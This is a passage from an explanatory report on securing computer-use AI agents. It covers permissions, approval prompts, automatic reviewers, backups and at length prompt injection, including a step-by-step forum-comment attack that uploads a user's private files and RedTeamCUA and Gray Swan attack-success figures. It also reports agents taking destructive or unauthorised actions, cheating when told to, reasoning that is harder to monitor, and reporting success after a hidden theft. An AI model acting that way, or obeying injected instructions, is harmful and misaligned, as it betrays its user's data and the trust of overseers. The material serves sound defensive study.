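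| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Unauthorised communication | 73 | 2.0% |
| Misuse of credentials | 49 | 1.4% |

The classifier rated 3.4% of the reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 79% as minor or negligible. Nobody has verified the reports. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because people rarely post about a task that went well and the total number of tasks is unknown. The sources attract programmers, so coding agents are probably overrepresented. The collection is most useful as a list of what can go wrong. It suggests that overeager agents are a more common complaint than agents that misuse passwords.

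### Separate accounts and limited permissions

The simplest way to limit damage is to keep the agent away from things it doesn't need. A user can give it a separate account, or a virtual machine with copies of only the relevant files. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the originals survive.

This is less convenient, because someone has to copy the files in and the results out, and the agent can't use programs the user is already signed in to. Many personal tasks also need wide access. In MYPCBENCH, the benchmark built around one man's computer, an agent that can't read the bank account can't work out whether he can afford two trips.

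Permissions offer a compromise. Xu and colleagues include them in a task's definition, along with its goal and constraints. For the user who has moved house, the agent might be allowed to read the tenancy agreement, edit one spreadsheet and draft emails, but not to send them or open other folders.

Such limits work best when software outside the model enforces them, because a model can recognise that an action is unsafe and still take it, as o4-mini did. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang reports that researchers at the company Cogent told five leading models to cheat. One fixed rule, applied whenever a model called a tool, cut successful cheats by about 79%. The figure comes from the company's own blog, and it doesn't show how much damage the rule would prevent in normal work, where models aren't told to cheat.

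Fixed rules are also hard to write for a whole computer. A rule against deleting files fails if the agent can overwrite them with empty ones. Blocking the command line prevents this but removes the agent's fastest way to do legitimate work.

### Asking the user first

For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment, the harness can require the user's approval. This protects the user only if three things happen: the harness asks about the harmful action, the user reads the request, and the user sees the problem. If $c$, $r$ and $d$ are the shares of cases in which each happens, given that the previous one has, the share of harmful actions that approval stops is

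$$c \times r \times d$$

Suppose the harness requests approval for 90% of harmful actions, and the user reads half of those requests and recognizes the problem in 80% of the ones they read. The approval step then stops only 36% of harmful actions.

How often people approve desktop agents' requests without reading them seems largely unmeasured, so there is no reliable figure for $r$. Benchmarks don't help much, because OSWorld 2.0 uses a simulated user and OpenAI ran its comparison between companies without confirmation requests. $r$ will probably fall as requests become more frequent, since most of them will be harmless.

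Frequent requests also use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Twenty requests at 15 seconds each take five minutes. On an average OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use saved only enough money to pay for about 11 minutes of a person's time.

A harness should therefore ask rarely and say exactly what will happen. A user can't tell from "Run the tidying script?" that the script deletes everything, but would see the problem in "Delete 214 files from Documents?" OpenAI describes a similar policy for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model fills in routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model may continue on a sensible assumption, but it waits before making consequential decisions.

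### Automatic review and backups

An automatic reviewer can check every request without fatigue. In OpenAI's test, Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes by about 80%, from 22.0% to 4.3%. It cut GPT-6 Astra's by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. One likely reason is that Astra already avoids the obvious mistakes, and the mistakes it still makes are also hard for a reviewer to recognise.

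A reviewer is useful only if the agent accepts its decisions. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal, even when OpenAI had made the review easy to evade and the task impossible to complete otherwise. However, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. That could weaken safeguards that read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

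OpenAI warns that its safety checks for Astra can also slow, pause or stop harmless tasks. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using OpenAI's API, the task stops.

Backups help when every other safeguard has missed a mistake. They need to be stored where the agent can't write, because an agent that is clearing disk space might delete them too. They should also go back far enough to cover errors the user finds late, such as a wrong address in a spreadsheet that nobody opens until the next bill. Restoring a single file is usually easy, but restoring the whole machine also discards whatever the user has done since the last backup.

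Restoring a backup can't undo some kinds of damage. If an agent publishes an access key, the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one, because someone may already have copied it. If the agent emails bank statements to the landlord, deleting the message from the user's computer doesn't delete the landlord's copy. An email program that holds each message for a few minutes before sending gives the user a chance to cancel it, but delays every message.

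## How can an attacker turn the agent against its user?

An attacker can place instructions in a web page, email, file or chat message that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The best models of 2026 resist almost all such attacks in their developers' tests. But an attacker can try many times, and a single success does more harm when the agent controls a whole computer.

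### Why a model can mistake content for a command

Most programs keep commands and data separate. A spreadsheet program, for example, displays the text in a cell without acting on it, even if the text is an instruction. A language model doesn't have this separation. In the agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the history $h_t$ contains the user's request, the harness's instructions and the pages the agent has read, all as one sequence of tokens. Anyone who can write part of a page the agent reads can therefore write part of $h_t$ and make some actions more likely.

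The harness can label each part of the input with its origin. But the model learns from examples how much weight to give these labels, so they work only most of the time. According to *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025), computer-use agents are vulnerable because they do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, for example, required the agent to follow a PDF guide. The agent therefore can't ignore all such instructions and has to judge which ones serve the user's request. An attacker tries to make harmful instructions look as if they do.

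### From a forum comment to a private folder

Suppose the user who has moved house needs a program for signing the tenancy agreement, and asks the agent to install one by following a guide on a forum. An attacker who expects such requests has posted a comment below the guide.

1. The agent opens the guide, and the harness gives the model the whole page, including the comment.
2. The comment presents an extra action as a necessary part of the installation, and the model accepts this.
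3. The agent opens a terminal and collects the user's private documents.
4. It uploads them to a place that the attacker can read.
5. It installs the program and reports success.

A browser agent confined to one tab could make the same mistake at step 2, but it has no terminal and can't read the documents.

The user may not notice anything, because the program works. When Liao and colleagues had agents carry out such tasks from start to finish, the agents completed the user's goals as often as the attacker's. The agent's record would show the upload, but few people read a long list of actions after a task seems to have gone well.

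### How RedTeamCUA tests these attacks

Earlier test environments covered either websites or the desktop, so researchers couldn't use them to follow an attack from one to the other. RedTeamCUA combines OSWorld's virtual machine with private copies of a web forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The agent can do real damage there, but only to a machine the researchers can reset.

Some earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled the whole web page and could add pop-ups or hidden elements. In RedTeamCUA, the attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. The attacker can't change the agent's own instructions or see the user's request, and so has to guess what visitors to the page will want.

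Liao and colleagues created 864 cases by combining nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 attacker goals. The goals cover stealing files, damaging data and making the computer or its services unavailable. Each combination has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the attacker's instructions can be in ordinary language or code.

In the main tests, the agent starts on the page that contains the attack, because an agent that couldn't find the page would otherwise look secure. The attempt rate is the share of cases in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, as judged by a language model that reads the record. The attack success rate is the share in which a script confirms the harm. Each case runs three times and counts as a success if any run succeeds, so the rates for a single run would be lower.

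| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with a user who stops flagged attacks | 14.1% | 7.6% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Specialised training for computer use didn't make Claude 3.7 Sonnet safer. The ordinary version had an attack success rate of 39.3%, slightly lower than that of the specialised version.

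Theft had the largest gap between attempted and completed attacks. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88% of the thefts and completed none. Deleting a file takes one command, but stealing it requires finding it, copying it and sending it through an unfamiliar site. Thefts succeeded more often in the chat program, up to 33% of the time, probably because chat programs are built for sending things. Liao and colleagues also suspect that agents trust a direct message more than a public comment.

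A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is not capable enough to finish the attack, in which case a better model would be more dangerous. Giving agents accessibility trees lowered the rate but could make them worse at the user's task. More detailed requests from the user also lowered the rate, since they left the agent less to decide from the page.

### When more capable agents became easier to exploit

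Liao and colleagues then chose 50 cases in which attacks had worked especially well and had agents do the whole task from the beginning. Because of this selection, the rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an average attack works.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Cases in which the agent didn't reach the page | Cases in which it recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
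| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 0 | 25 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 38 of 46 cases, and the others are out of 50. Attacks succeeded at the same rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, but they failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got lost or failed to finish the attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised half of the attacks and carried out all the rest. This change matters because an agent that recognises attacks can get better at its work without becoming easier to exploit.

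Operator's attack success rate on these cases was 42% when the user approved everything and 10% when the user stopped flagged attacks. The lower rate depends on the user always paying attention.

### Attack rates in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests, puts the model's resistance to attacks in outside content at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The failure rate is therefore 0.21%, compared with 0.01% for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the previous generation, GPT-5.6, also failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content than when they came directly from the user.

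OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so the internal tests may resemble what Astra practised on. Gray Swan provides a more independent check, with 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions in early 2026. They cover coding, computer use and other tools, and their goals include stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The benchmark estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

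| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, which summarises results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The two companies may have selected different attacks and used different safeguards, so the table is better evidence of each company's progress than of Anthropic's lead. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark. The table doesn't cover newer versions such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

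The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove the true success rate is zero. If attacks had an independent 2.3% chance of succeeding in each scenario, they would still fail in all 129 about one time in 20. The result is for browser agents in Anthropic's own software, and a developer who puts the same model in another harness may not have the same protections.

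OpenAI also tested whether an agent follows instructions on a message board it finds while browsing. The board encouraged visitors to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra still interacted with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

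### Why 1% per attempt isn't 1% per user

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the result is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
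| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each attempt here is one encounter with an attack, not one task, so users whose agents never open a malicious page don't face this risk. But one malicious comment on a popular page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.21% chance of obeying, the attack will succeed against about 21 users.

Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports, from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. The rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always.

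This is probably because some scenarios resist every attempt while others fail quickly. If so, the average rate overstates the danger to users in robust scenarios and understates it in weak ones. An attacker who can experiment will concentrate on the weak ones.

Results in the same system card varied widely by setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without safeguards. A low attack success rate in coding is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model is when it controls the screen.

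### What task-specific models and add-ons expose

A harness that calls other models gives an attacker more places to interfere. One is the grounding model, which works from an image. Experiments have long shown that changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. An altered picture on a web page might similarly make a grounding model return the position of "Pay" when the planner asked for "Cancel". The planner's reasoning would still look sensible, because only the coordinates would be wrong. RedTeamCUA doesn't test this, since its attacks use text.

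Developers often download small models from public websites, so an attacker could publish a tampered copy under a familiar name. The copy might work normally on benchmarks and fail only when a certain image appears on the screen. Researchers have built such hidden triggers into image classifiers, so passing an ordinary accuracy test doesn't show that a downloaded model is safe. Fixing the version and checking its digital signature protect against later tampering, but don't help if the original publisher is dishonest.

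RedTeamCUA provides more direct evidence about unsafe installations. Three of its nine tasks involve installing software, and attackers can add harmful steps to the instructions. Agents in the benchmark often attempted the harmful actions, which suggests that they shouldn't choose and install their own helpers from public pages.

Add-ons called skills create a similar problem. A skill is a package of instructions, tool access and sometimes code that an agent loads when a task needs it. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious author doesn't have to disguise them as ordinary content. Badhe and colleagues point out that, unlike a simple tool with a fixed format, a skill can be only partly verified before use. They propose that a skill $s$ should run only if

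$$T_s \subseteq T_{\text{permitted}}$$

Here $T_s$ is the set of tools the skill uses, and $T_{\text{permitted}}$ is the set the current task allows. The rule would stop a skill for formatting letters from opening a terminal. But if the task allows the agent to read files and send email, a malicious skill could use those two tools to send the tenancy agreement to a stranger.

Calling another provider's model can expose private data even without an attack. Agent S2's visual expert, for example, receives the whole screenshot. If that model runs on another company's servers, a request to find one button can also reveal an open email or a bank balance. This follows from the design, because the call can't work without sending the image. The harm depends on what the provider stores and who can read it. The harness could crop the image first, but a grounding model may need the surrounding headings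 to tell two similar buttons apart.

### Training models to resist

In adversarial training, an automated attacker produces attacks, and the agent earns a reward for completing the user's task without obeying them. OpenAI credits this method with Astra's improvement, including the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. Training needs no extra model call during the task and can protect every action channel at once.

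Attackers can get around training against prompt injection by inventing attacks it didn't cover. Claude Opus 4.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning to resist such attacks and also had detection mechanisms, yet 83% of RedTeamCUA's selected attacks succeeded against it. RedTeamCUA also tested Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to prioritize trusted instructions, and found that it still followed malicious instructions in about half of the tasks.

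Training can also make an agent too suspicious. An agent that treats every instruction in a document as an attack can't follow an installation guide or a company's expense policy. A developer should therefore measure both how often the agent resists attacks and how often it completes legitimate tasks like these. OpenAI says it trains for both.

### Screening what the agent reads

A separate classifier can inspect pages and files before the agent acts on them. Liao and colleagues tested two such systems, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, on their 50 selected cases, and the best version detected only 30% of the attacks. Safeguards did better for Claude Opus 4.6 on graphical interfaces, cutting the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

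False alarms make a classifier disruptive. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. Over 10,000 pages, it would raise about 100 false alarms and probably catch the one attack. If the harness stops the task or asks the user at every alarm, the agent becomes tiresome to use.

A simpler option is to tell the agent in its instructions to watch for attacks and keep to the user's request. With such a warning, attacks still succeeded about 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and against Operator without user checks. If the test used RedTeamCUA's usual setup, where the agent starts on the malicious page, the warning roughly halved the success rate, since attacks in these cases succeeded 94% to 100% of the time without it. The warning is worth including, but it can't protect a computer on its own.

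### Keeping instructions and data apart by design

A harness can also enforce the separation that the model can't guarantee. In one design, the planner receives only the user's request and writes the plan before the agent reads anything else. A second model, with no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns values in a fixed format, such as a date or a price. The harness then runs only the planned actions. A malicious comment can still change a value, but it can't add an upload to the plan.

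The design makes the agent less flexible. If a letter turns out to be read-only, the agent can't add a step to save an editable copy unless the plan already allowed for that. The design also can't handle the forum example at all, because there the user wants the page to determine what the agent does.

Some task-specific models offer a limited form of this protection. A grounding model that can return only two numbers can't pass an attacker's sentence on to the planner, but a text-recognition model can, because it returns whatever text the image contains. The protection is also lost if the planner looks at the same screenshot, as it does in Agent S2.

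### Limiting what one session can combine

To steal data, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted content, have access to private data, and be able to send that data out. A harness can prevent theft by never allowing all three in one session. For the house move, the agent could read the tenancy agreement and edit the letter in a session without internet access, then visit the forum in another session without access to personal files. The user would then have to copy information between the two sessions.

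OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT applies a similar idea. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, it limits or disables risky features such as web browsing. OpenAI also added an "Elevated Risk" label that warns users before actions such as opening external links. Lockdown Mode protects data even if the model fails to recognise an attack, but it removes features that many tasks need. An agent without web browsing can't compare removal companies or change an address at an online shop.

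Limits that prevent data theft may not prevent an attacker from destroying data. An attacker can delete files without any way to send data out, as long as the agent reads the malicious content and can change the disk. In RedTeamCUA, attacks that damaged data generally succeeded more often than attacks that stole it. A session that reads public pages should therefore run on a disposable virtual machine and have no access to private data.

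None of these defences removes the underlying weakness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Developers should therefore assume that some attack will eventually work and decide in advance what the agent could reach when it does. For example, an agent that compares removal companies doesn't need the user's passwords, and one that pays bills doesn't need to read forum comments.
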